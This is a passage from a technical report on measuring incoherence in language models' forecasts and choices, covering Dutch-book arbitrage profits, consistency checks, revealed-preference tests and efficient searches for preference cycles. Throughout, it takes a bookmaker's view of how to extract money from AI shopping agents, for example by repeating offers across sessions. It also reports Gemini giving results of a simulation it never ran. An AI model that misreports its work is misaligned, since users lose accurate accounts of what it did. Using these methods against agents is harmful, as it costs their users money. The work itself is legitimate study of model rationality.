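Andrews and Sarkar show that the arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the agent's probabilities to the closest coherent set, where distance is the largest difference on any single event. In the example, raising the first two probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would be enough.

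No set of bets guarantees a profit at coherent prices. If each of the agent's prices is within d of the matching price in some coherent set, then trading at the agent's prices improves the bookmaker's payoff by at most d per unit staked. With a total stake of 1, the guaranteed profit therefore can't exceed d. If d is the smallest such bound, the minimax theorem from game theory shows that some set of bets guarantees a profit of d.

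The bookmaker can use this second reading to work out how accurate the preference map has to be. If every recorded price is within 0.001 of the true price, the computed profit is within 0.001 of the true profit. The reading also limits how much incoherence rounding can create. Rounding probabilities to the nearest 5% moves each by at most 0.025, so it can't by itself produce an arbitrage profit above 0.025. With Andrews and Sarkar's four decimal places, the limit is 0.00005.

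A profit of zero means only that the agent's probabilities for the listed events are coherent, since adding an event can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. It doesn't mean that the forecasts are accurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

### Arbitrage profits of 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two shares for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. They showed each model the share's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They then divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations, and asked about every combination of these ranges except "none of them" and "any of them", which left 14 of the 16 combinations.

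GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average arbitrage profit, 0.0021 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199. A bookmaker who could stake $1,000 at each model's stated probabilities would make about $2 on average from GPT-OSS-120B and $199 from Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's low result was not entirely surprising, because the researchers had made it their main model after early tests on other data suggested that it was unusually coherent. Even so, its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six.

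The models differed much less in accuracy than in arbitrage profit. Their average squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, and only 32 of the 105 pairs of models had clearly different errors, while 101 pairs had clearly different arbitrage profits. The rankings by accuracy and by arbitrage profit were still similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical orders). A bookmaker who wants an easy target could therefore start with the least accurate forecasters, since accuracy is often public.

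Nobody could have collected these profits, because the models only stated probabilities and were never offered bets. Andrews and Sarkar present the profits only as a measure of incoherence. Even the models that Smolin and Wilder found to bet close to their stated probabilities might keep a small margin. If an agent buys at 0.005 below its stated probability and sells at 0.005 above it, the bookmaker's profit falls by 0.005 for each unit staked. With that margin, a bookmaker could have profited from GPT-OSS-120B on only about 15 of the 100 stock-days.

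### Linked events

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about two shares at once. With 14 events for each share and no event connecting the two, the arbitrage profit was the larger of the two shares' separate profits. This is because combining logically unconnected groups of events doesn't create a new Dutch book, and a bookmaker with a fixed total stake does best by betting only on the more profitable group.

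They then added 16 events that combine the two shares, such as "share A makes a small rise and share B makes a small fall". This raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's entire profit on a single share. The new events create more sums that have to agree. For example, the probability that A makes a small rise must equal the sum of the probabilities that it does so together with each of B's four ranges.

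Having more events could by itself explain the increase, so the researchers also compared sets of exactly eight events. Each set contained the four ranges for one share and four combined events. In the linked sets, the combined events completed one of these sums, while in the others they were spread over different sums. The profit was about 0.001 higher for the linked sets. In a similar test with two days instead of two shares, the difference was 0.002.

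Profits were also higher for distant events. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the average profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the average for the next day. Distant and interconnected questions may therefore be good places to look for Dutch books, although an agent's user is unlikely to want many bets on them.

### How the computation grows

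According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), the time needed to solve the program grows only polynomially with the number of events and atoms. But the number of atoms can grow much faster than the number of events. With four ranges a day, there are 4 atoms for one day, 256 for four days and more than a million for ten.

The number of atoms depends on how the events are logically connected. Twenty events that can happen in any combination have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, atoms. The earlier example of 1,000 events, exactly one of which will happen, has only 1,000. A bookmaker can also divide the events into logically unconnected groups and solve each group separately, since combining the groups creates no new Dutch books.

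For events in general, checking whether a whole set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, as Dragonevskiy (2026) explains in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, drawing on older results. No known method is fast in every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Checking only sets of at most k bets, for a fixed k, is much easier. With 100 events and three bets at a time, there are 161,700 small programs to solve, which a computer can do quickly. With 1,000 events, there are about 166 million.

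This shortcut misses some Dutch books. In the example of 1,000 events priced at 1/1,001 each, any 999 of the prices are coherent on their own, so the guaranteed profit requires all 1,000 bets, and a search limited to three bets would find nothing.

### Consistency checks for forecasters

Researchers used smaller checks before Andrews and Sarkar applied the full program to language models. According to Andrews, Paleka and colleagues (2025) test whether a forecaster's answers to a few related questions agree, using negations, conjunctions ("A and B") and conditional probabilities. For example, a forecaster that gives snow a probability of 1/5, and a late flight given snow a probability of 3/4, should give "snow and a late flight" a probability of 3/20. Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent forecasters were also more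 accurate.

They also measure violations by how much someone could improve the forecasts' accuracy score whatever happens. In the rain example, the agent gives probabilities of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain. Replacing them with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total squared error from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't. Incoherent forecasts always allow an improvement like this. This may be one reason coherence and accuracy go together, though the guaranteed improvement here is only 0.005.

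Filbry and colleagues applied three checks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B, and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-32B. They took questions about politics, business and other news from a public forecasting benchmark and wrote related versions of them. The table shows some of Gemini's answers. The last column is the bookmaker's guaranteed profit from staking half a unit on each bet.

| Rule | First question | Second question | Profit |
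|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan by September 2026: 35% | It does not: 88% | 0.115 |
| A narrower event is no more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026: 60% | At least 75%: 80% | 0.10 |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | At least 1,000 deaths in a conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll that reaches four figures: 10% | 0.035 |

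When the researchers put each question in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, with the model's earlier answers in context, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

The rates from the separate chats make the models look easier to exploit than they are, because Filbry and colleagues counted violations of any size. They reason that the bookmaker can turn any discrepancy into a large loss by raising the stakes, but this is true only if the agent accepts bets of any size at exactly its stated probabilities. Their test of narrower events also gave each model many chances to fail, since each scenario had six thresholds and a model failed if any of the 15 possible pairs was out of order.

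The bookmaker also has to be right about how the events are logically related. Filbry and colleagues treat two questions as equivalent, one asking whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the other whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. Qwen gave the first 70% and the second 60%, so a bookmaker might sell a bet on the first and buy a bet on the second for a profit of 0.10. But a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. If that happened, the bookmaker would pay out 1, receive nothing and lose 0.90 overall. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this problem by defining their events as ranges of numbers. A bookmaker who takes events from ordinary questions would need to check their wording carefully.

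### The most a bookmaker can take when an agent updates badly

The program above uses probabilities from a single moment. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a bookmaker can take from an agent that updates its probabilities incoherently when it gets new information.

Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.30 to a flight being late and 0.2 to snow. Tomorrow, it will raise the probability of a late flight to 0.5 if it learns that it has snowed, and otherwise lower it to 0.15. By the agent's own figures, its average probability tomorrow will be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.22, which doesn't match today's 0.30.

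Let D be the total variation distance between today's forecast and the average of tomorrow's, which is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Here it is 0.08. The bookmaker makes three trades, each with a stake of α:

1. Today, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet that pays α if the flight is late, for 0.30α.
2. Also today, the bookmaker buys from the agent a contract that pays α times the agent's price for a late flight tomorrow. The agent thinks this is worth 0.22α.
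3. Tomorrow, the bookmaker buys a bet on a late flight back from the agent at tomorrow's price, whatever it is.

Tomorrow, the agent pays the bookmaker under the second contract and receives the same amount for the third. When the flight lands, the first and third bets cancel. The agent has lost 0.08α whether or not it snows and whether or not the flight is late.

To limit the stakes, Reason and colleagues require the agent always to have enough money for the most it might owe on the contracts it has sold. An agent with $1,000 can then trade at a stake of up to 1,000/1.08, or about $926, and loses about $74. In general, they prove that the largest guaranteed loss is a fraction

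D / (1 + D)

of the agent's wealth, and that no other set of bets allowed by their rules does better. Since D can't exceed 1, one piece of news can never cost the agent more than half its wealth.

The rules allow separate bets on the flight and on the snow, but not the bet Lewis's strategy uses, which is a bet on the flight that is refunded if it doesn't snow. So an agent with a D of zero can still lose money to Lewis's strategy. If it gives a late flight 0.22 today, that price matches its average, but it may still have quoted 0.75 for "late, given snow" and then move to only 0.5 when it snows. A bookmaker should therefore ask a copy for its conditional prices as well.

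If a copy's answers vary between sessions, the bookmaker's estimate of D tends to be too high, because D ignores the direction of a difference and random errors therefore don't cancel out. Reason and colleagues use a different measure in their experiments, partly because of this bias. They tested statistical models and models for tabular data, and found that accurate models were often less coherent than simpler ones.

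Filbry and colleagues' experiments give some evidence about how language models update. They told models the initial probabilities of several invented proteins and the result of a laboratory measurement, then asked for new probabilities. In one example, Gemma gave the most likely protein 64% with reasoning turned off and the correct 97% with reasoning turned on. In a harder example, Gemini couldn't run the simulation it needed but reported results as if it had, giving 85% to a protein whose correct probability was 26%. When it could run code, it came close to the right answers. A bookmaker looking for agents that update badly should therefore try cheap ones that answer without reasoning, and confirm that the prices they adopt after seeing the evidence differ from the conditional prices they gave beforehand.

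### Are language models bound to be incoherent?

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are open to Dutch books because they produce text by predicting the next word. When asked for a probability, a model gives the figure most likely to come next rather than averaging over the possibilities it considers.

Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and that the model gives weight to three views of them. Each view is coherent.

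| Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

If the model always gives its most likely answer, it gives 30% for A and 40% for B, since the first view has the largest weight. It also gives 30% for "A or B", because two views agree on that number and their combined weight of 0.6 exceeds the first view's 0.4. In Goldstein's casino game, it pays $30 for a $100 bet on A and $40 for one on B, and sells a $100 bet on "A or B" for $30, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A person with the same views could average them to get coherent probabilities of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

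The argument applies mainly to questions asked in separate sessions, and Goldstein accepts that a model may be coherent within one conversation. He also assumes that the model is uncertain enough for no single view to have half the weight, and that its word probabilities reflect the meaning of the questions.

The measurements support his conclusion better than his explanation. None of the 15 models in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment was perfectly coherent when questioned in separate sessions, and coherence improved greatly when models could see related questions together. But all 15 predict the next word, and the arbitrage profit that can be made from them differs by a factor of about 100, so next-word prediction can't explain why some are more exploitable than others.

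GPT-OSS-120B's steady answers provide a closer test. In Goldstein's example, a model that drew its answers at random according to the weights would give the same probability for A five times in a row less than 2% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability five times in a row on 95% of the questions. Its inconsistencies therefore mostly reflect conflicts between the steady probabilities it gives for different questions, rather than random variation.

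Counting mistakes may explain some of these inconsistencies. In the worked example above, the model had seen 60 daily returns, and 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167 are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. It may have counted 24 days in the first range and 23 in the second, then miscounted when another session asked about both ranges together, since 24 and 23 make 47, not 49. Consistent with this, GPT-OSS-120B's profit fell when the researchers supplied the counts and rose when they told it to count for itself.

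Dragonevskiy gives another reason to expect incoherence between sessions. Suppose a model is trained perfectly on text by two groups of authors who tend to write in different styles, and one group asserts a claim that the other denies. The model will give the claim a probability of, say, 0.6 when a question is in the first group's style and 0.4 when it is in the second's. A bookmaker can buy the bet in the second style and sell it in the first for a profit of 0.20. The model's answers are coherent within each style, and more training on the same text won't remove the difference.

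Dragonevskiy's experiments on four small open-weight models fit this account. Within a single question format, the median arbitrage profit was between 0 and 0.024. Arbitrage between a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English yielded an average profit of 0.02 to 0.15. Profits also varied by topic. For the largest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the median profit from bets on a claim and its negation or paraphrase was zero for claims about countries' capitals but 0.43 for claims about which of two mountains is higher.

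Dragonevskiy warns that some of the low figures come from overconfidence. Qwen2.5-7B was almost certain of nearly all its answers, right or wrong, and a model that assigns every claim a probability of 0 or 1 can be perfectly coherent while being badly mistaken.

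## Testing language models' choices for consistency

Arbitrage profit measures how inconsistent an agent's probabilities are. Economists can similarly measure how inconsistent someone's preferences are, using only a record of what they bought at different prices. They call this approach revealed preference because it infers preferences from choices instead of asking about them. A bookmaker can apply it to a copy of a shopping agent by giving the copy a budget, changing the prices and recording what it buys.

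### Choices from a budget

Suppose a copy has 10 to spend on tea and coffee. When a packet of tea costs 1 and a packet of coffee costs 2, it buys basket X (2 packets of tea and 4 of coffee). When the prices are swapped, it buys basket Y (4 packets of tea and 2 of coffee).

| Basket | Cost when tea is 1 and coffee is 2 | Cost when tea is 2 and coffee is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X: 2 tea, 4 coffee | 10 (bought) | 8 |
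| Y: 4 tea, 2 coffee | 8 | 10 (bought) |

Each purchase is reasonable on its own, but no stable ranking of the baskets explains both. The copy bought X at the first prices, when it could have had Y with 2 left over, and bought Y at the second prices, when it could have had X with 2 left over.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) makes this precise. A basket is revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. If X is revealed preferred to Y and Y to Z, then X is also revealed preferred to Z. Under GARP, if X is revealed preferred to Z, the agent never buys Z at prices where X is strictly cheaper. In the example, the first purchase reveals a preference for X over Y, and the second purchase breaks the axiom.

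In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices obeys GARP if and only if some well-behaved utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives each basket a score, and it explains a choice if no affordable basket scored higher. "Well-behaved" means continuous, strictly increasing and concave, so more is always better and a mix of two equally good baskets is at least as good as either. For purchases, the theorem plays the role that the Dutch book theorem and its converse play for betting quotients. If a bookmaker's records of purchases obey GARP, they contain no exploitable cycle, though a purchase at new prices might still create one.

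### How much money a violation exposes

Almost everyone breaks GARP occasionally, so economists also measure how badly. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index is the largest number e, between 0 and 1, for which some well-behaved utility function assigns each chosen basket at least as much utility as any basket costing no more than e times what the agent spent. An index of 1 means the choices obey GARP. In the example, the index is 0.8. At that value, each purchase is compared only with baskets costing up to 8. The rejected basket costs exactly 8, so the choices reveal no strict preference that could be contradicted.

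The money pump index, which the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed in 2011, is closer to what a bookmaker wants to know. Suppose the agent holds Y when tea costs 1 and coffee costs 2. The bookmaker offers X in exchange for Y and a payment of 2. This is the choice the agent has already made, since it bought X when it could have had Y and kept 2. When the prices change, the bookmaker offers Y in exchange for X and another 2. The agent ends up with Y again and is 4 poorer. It spent 20 on the two baskets, so the index is

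[(10 − 8) + (10 − 8)] / (10 + 10) = 0.20.

For a longer cycle, each purchase contributes the amount the agent spent minus what the next basket in the cycle would have cost at the same prices. The numerator is the sum of these differences, and the denominator is the total spent.

The two indices can differ widely for the same agent, because Afriat's index depends only on the swap in a cycle with the smallest gain relative to the budget, while a bookmaker profits from every swap. Suppose that at the second prices Y still cost 10 but X cost 9.90. Shrinking the budgets by just over 1% would remove the contradiction, so Afriat's index is 0.99 and the agent looks almost perfectly consistent. But the bookmaker could still collect 2 on one swap and 0.10 on the other, which is 10.5% of the agent's spending.

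### GPT-3.5's budgets in 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, ran the first test of this kind on a language model. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at each of 25 randomly generated sets of prices. The goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran the test 100 times for each pair of goods, for a total of 10,000 decisions, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans.

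GPT-3.5's choices were highly consistent with GARP for all four kinds of goods, and it scored higher than the people did on Afriat's index. Raising the temperature or telling the model to act as someone of a particular age or sex made little difference.

Two changes in the format did lower the scores considerably. One stated prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets the same. The other had the model choose from a list of 11 baskets instead of dividing the points freely. Both changes made the task more like shopping, where prices are usually per item and the buyer picks from what is on offer, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how consistently a shopping agent of that generation would choose.

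An agent can also score highly without much thought. If it always spends half its points on each good, it obeys GARP perfectly, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. This agent may serve its user badly, but a bookmaker cannot use it as a money pump.

### Choices between gambles and portfolios

Most later tests use pairs of options, as in the A, B, C example of a money pump. They check for transitivity, which requires that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) uses gambles that psychologists designed to catch people violating this axiom. In one set, which Amos Tversky devised in 1969, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. Someone who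 ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize in each neighbouring pair but the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their preferences form a cycle.

They tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five sets of gambles, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. They found substantial evidence of intransitive choices in only 11 cases, all from the versions that Meta had tuned for conversation, which people use to build agents. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because a model that chose at random would also have passed. No option would beat another more than half the time, so there would be no cycle to detect.

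Buchanan and Foster avoided some of this uncertainty by reading choice probabilities from the models' scores where possible. To test transitivity, they had models compare three portfolios in pairs, each portfolio described by an expected return and a standard deviation. They counted only cases in which the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, and recorded how often the third choice agreed with it. Of the 12 models, four scored 100%, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and only Claude 4.5 Haiku scored below 95%, with 85.7%. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model favoured it.

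The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option nobody should want should not change the relative odds of choosing the other two. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. A score of 1 means the odds between the original two stayed the same, and a score of 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. A seller can exploit this weakness without a preference cycle by changing which other options the agent sees.

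The placement of options also affected choices. When offered two identical portfolios, GPT-4o gave one label more than 99% of the probability on average. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders to remove this bias before testing transitivity, so an agent that sees each pair in only one order could make cyclic choices more often than they found. They argue that these distortions change a model's choice only when it is close to indifferent.

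Tak and colleagues compared models with reasoning turned on and off, using their own tests of four axioms, including transitivity. Models complied with the axioms more consistently when they reasoned first, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even the basic requirements, and left them out of the rest of their analysis of preferences. Telling a reasoning model to feel an emotion slightly lowered its compliance.

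### Cycles and capability

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models also cycle less. In one experiment, each of their 20 models chose 900 times which of two questions to answer. The questions came from Quora, except for a group that the researchers generated from the models' own free writing. The researchers then counted how many sets of three questions formed a cycle. The correlation between the share of cycles and a model's score on an index of general capability was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

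Some of the weaker models cycle because they favour options in a particular position. Llama 3.3 70B had the most extreme bias, favouring the first option by a factor of 257 on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks. Given two equally attractive tasks, models that didn't reason before answering would choose the one in their favoured position about 92% of the time on average, compared with 64% for models that did. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions and to −0.25 on GDPval. With 13 models, the GDPval correlation could easily be chance.

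Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models because a cycle is equally incoherent whatever caused it. A bookmaker would agree, provided that the live agent will see the options in the same order as the copy did. But the evidence that more capable models have more consistent preferences, rather than a weaker tendency to choose by position, is good for the Quora questions and poor for GDPval.

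### One noisy ranking or several

A language model whose answers vary between queries can produce cycles even if its underlying ranking is consistent. Most researchers have explained cycles this way. They usually assume that each option has a fixed score, and that the agent compares two options by adding random noise to both scores and picking the higher total. Any cycles are then caused by the noise and would average out with more data.

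Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that this is wrong. They asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets: 50 jokes, 50 American cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life and 50 people. For each pair of people, the model had to choose which one to sacrifice to a runaway car. Each model saw each pair repeatedly, in both orders and under four versions of the instructions.

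If a model's choices come from fixed scores with independent noise, and it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because A is even further ahead of C than B is. Chawla and colleagues measured how far models fell short of this minimum on average and compared the result with simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfall was larger for every model on every task, even when they looked at one version of the instructions and one order at a time, so neither the wording nor the order explains it. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

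Their control for labels is weaker. They labeled the two options with random letters, but the paper's algorithm draws the letters once for each pair and keeps them in every prompt about that pair. A model's tendency to pick certain letters would distort its choices differently from pair to pair, and could account for part of the excess.

A model can also break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. One that picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60% breaks the rule but still ranks A first and C last. Some violations are cycles, though. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

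Chawla and colleagues draw their explanation from voting theory. Suppose a model draws on three rankings equally often, ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from best to worst. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model therefore makes each of these choices with probability 2/3, and together they form a cycle. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models acquire such rankings from text by millions of authors with different values, and from training on the feedback of many people.

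A fitted model with up to five rankings, each with its own weight, predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking in most cases. The improvement was largest for the isotopes and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for the cities and jokes. On factual questions, the separate rankings often reflected confusion about particular items. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Sets of three cities that included Denver broke the rule 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%.

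The mixture doesn't explain all of the inconsistency. In 8 of the 28 model-task combinations, the fit needed only one ranking, even though the earlier test had found more inconsistency than one noisy ranking allows. For example, Gemma 4 31B's choices about the car dilemmas reduced to a single ranking, yet had an excess shortfall of 0.033. Chawla and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as noise correlated between comparisons, or comparison on several criteria at once, like Gustafsson's shopper who takes whichever option is better on two criteria out of three.

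### A stricter test on moral choices

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested the mixture account directly and found little support for it. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, each violating one of seven moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which was worse. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets of judgments per model and 60 in all. The researchers read the choice probabilities from each model's first token, which avoided sampling noise.

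In 36 of the 60 sets, the options the model chose more often in each pair fitted a single ranking. If the choices had been random, fewer than one set in 400 would have fitted one. In only 8 sets did the model follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and 6 of those sets came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings.

To fit a mixture, the probabilities have to obey the rule

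P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

for every three options, along with some further conditions when there are more than five. The reason is that any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. Its more frequent choices fit the ranking ABC, but no mixture of rankings could produce them.

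The results from Wasson and colleagues and from Chawla and colleagues are compatible. A mixture of rankings can predict choices better than one noisy ranking without describing them exactly, and the test on moral choices did not allow for small deviations. A model that picked A over B and B over C 99% of the time, but A over C only 97% of the time, would fail the test. Wasson and colleagues also used models only with reasoning turned off, while some of Chawla and colleagues' models reasoned before choosing.

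The most useful finding for a bookmaker is that averaging can hide a model's inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a stable ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of those models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, the averaged ranking did not match any of the model's separate sets. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A bookmaker who shows a copy each pair in both orders to cancel out position bias should keep the two sets of answers separate, because averaging them might remove a cycle that the live agent would show whenever it sees the options in one order.

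### What each explanation means for a bookmaker

If cycles are noise, most cycles in a quickly made preference map are useless. A copy that chose at random would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three goods. Fifty goods make 19,600 such sets, so the map would show about 4,900 cycles, and none would be more likely than its reverse to appear in the live agent. Repeating the questions removes these cycles.

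Noise can still be exploited in another way if the agent meets each offer in a fresh session. Suppose an agent picks A over B 80% of the time and holds A. The bookmaker offers B in exchange for A and a tiny fee, and repeats the offer until the agent accepts, which takes five attempts on average. The bookmaker then offers A back for B and another tiny fee, which takes 1.25 attempts on average. The agent ends up with A again but has paid two fees, even though it has no preference cycle. The fee must be small enough not to change the agent's choices much, and the scheme fails if any part of the agent's software keeps a record of the refused offers.

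If the agent draws on several rankings, its chance of completing the cycle depends on how long it keeps each one. With the three rankings in the voting example, an agent that draws a new ranking for every offer accepts all three swaps, completing the cycle, with a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. An agent that keeps one ranking for a whole session never completes it, because each ranking contradicts one of the three swaps. Chawla and colleagues' experiment doesn't show which behavior is more realistic, since each query contained a single comparison. A bookmaker would do better to spread the offers over separate sessions.

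The best target is a cycle too strong to come from any mixture of rankings. Every ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so in a mixture the probabilities of the three choices add up to at most 2. If a copy makes each of the three choices 90% of the time, they add up to 2.7, and at least part of the cycle must come from how the model compares the options. If its choices were independent, an agent like this would accept all three swaps 73% of the time without the bookmaker repeating any offer.

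### From a cycle to a trade

None of these tests shows that an agent would pay to trade around a cycle of its preferences. Some of them compare half-lives or moral violations, which nobody can sell to an agent. The gambles and portfolios are closer to goods, but models' choices cycled least on those tasks, perhaps because a model can compare two numbers with something like a formula.

The tests also forced a choice, since Chawla and colleagues discarded answers that didn't name one of the two options. An agent with a user's money can instead keep what it has. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, so they are reluctant to swap it. Economists call this the endowment effect, and Tak and colleagues found it reversed in reasoning models. If shopping agents share this tendency, they will be easier to draw into swaps than people are, but asking a model to choose between two options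 it doesn't already own can't reveal this.

A choice also doesn't show how much the agent would pay for the option it prefers. Suppose an agent holds A and would pay up to 0.50 to swap A for C, up to 0.40 to swap C for B, and up to 0.05 to swap B for A. A bookmaker who charges 0.10 per swap collects two fees before the agent refuses the last swap and keeps B. A bookmaker who knows all three limits can collect up to 0.95 and leave the agent with A again. Chen and colleagues' budgets include prices, but they don't determine these limits either, because leftover points had no use outside the task. The bookmaker has to find each limit by offering the copy that swap at different fees.

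## Searching for preference cycles with few queries

A bookmaker who wants a preference cycle may not need a complete preference map. Asking a copy once about each of the 1,225 pairs of 50 goods costs between $1.50 and $78 at the prices assumed earlier, depending on prompt length. But a shop with 1,000 goods has 499,500 pairs, and asking about them all with the longest prompts would cost about $32,000. We first work out how few questions are enough by assuming that the copy is never indifferent and always answers the same question the same way.

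### Why it is enough to look for cycles of three

A graph can represent the copy's preferences, with each good as a point and each choice as an arrow from the good the copy picks to the one it rejects. A preference cycle is a path that follows the arrows back to its start.

Suppose the copy picks A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. The bookmaker then asks it to choose between A and C. If the copy picks A, then A, C and D form a cycle. If it picks C, then A, B and C form one. Either way there is a cycle of three, and the same step shortens any longer cycle. So if an agent makes a strict choice between every pair of goods and has any cycle, it has a cycle of three.

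This also gives the bookmaker a quick way to shorten a long cycle. Asking which of two goods on opposite sides of a cycle of 50 is preferred leaves a cycle of 26, whatever the answer. Six such questions are enough to shorten the cycle from 50 goods to three.

A bookmaker who has asked about every pair of the 50 goods can count the cyclic triples without checking each one. In a triple with no cycle, exactly one good beats the other two, and a good that beats s others does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples. The number of cycles is therefore 19,600, the total number of triples, minus the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all 50 goods. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, collected all 10,296 comparisons between 144 scenarios, then looked for cycles in a random sample of triples. The same calculation would have counted the cycles among all 487,344 triples.

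### The number of questions needed to find a cycle

| Way of searching 50 goods | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every pair | 1,225 | Every cycle |
| Draw random triples | 150 on average, if 2% of triples are cyclic | One cycle |
| Ask about every pair within a group of ten | 45 per group | 2.4 cyclic triples per group on average, if 2% are cyclic |
| Run a knock-out | Fewer than 100 | A cycle, or a good that beats all the others |
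| Sort, then test distant pairs | Up to 237 for the sort, plus the tests | A ranking, and any large contradictions the tests hit |

If 2% of triples are cyclic, the bookmaker has to draw 50 random triples on average to find a cycle, at three questions each. There is a 36% chance of finding none in 50 triples and a 5% chance of finding none in 150. For a given share of cyclic triples, the number of goods makes no difference, so the average is still 150 questions with 1,000 goods.

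Testing random triples is inefficient because each answer is used only once. Comparing every pair among ten goods takes 45 questions and tests 120 triples, whereas 45 questions would cover only 15 random triples. Wang and colleagues used a similar design, dividing 200 questions into 20 groups of ten and having each model compare questions only within a group, so 900 comparisons covered 2,400 triples. The advantage is smaller when the cycles cluster. If every cycle involves the same good, only one of the five groups of ten contains it, and the bookmaker has to test three groups on average, or 135 questions.

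In a knock-out among 50 goods, the copy chooses between two goods at a time and the bookmaker drops the one it rejects, so one good survives after 49 questions. The bookmaker then tests the survivor against the goods it hasn't been compared with. If the copy picks one of them, X, over the survivor, there must be a cycle, because X lost to a good that lost to another, and so on up to the survivor. The cycle has at most seven goods, and the bookmaker can reduce it to three with three more questions. If the copy prefers the survivor to every other good, the survivor isn't part of any cycle, so the bookmaker can remove it and start again with the other 49.

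Sorting takes longer, because fifty goods have 50! possible orders and each answer at best halves the number that remain. Any method therefore needs at least 215 answers in the worst case. Inserting the goods one at a time into a growing list, and finding each place by bisection, takes at most 237. This never reveals a cycle on its own, because none of the answers can contradict the list. But the copy picks each good in the finished list over the next one, so one more question can complete a cycle. If the copy picks the 40th good over the 10th, the 31 goods from the 10th to the 40th form a cycle.

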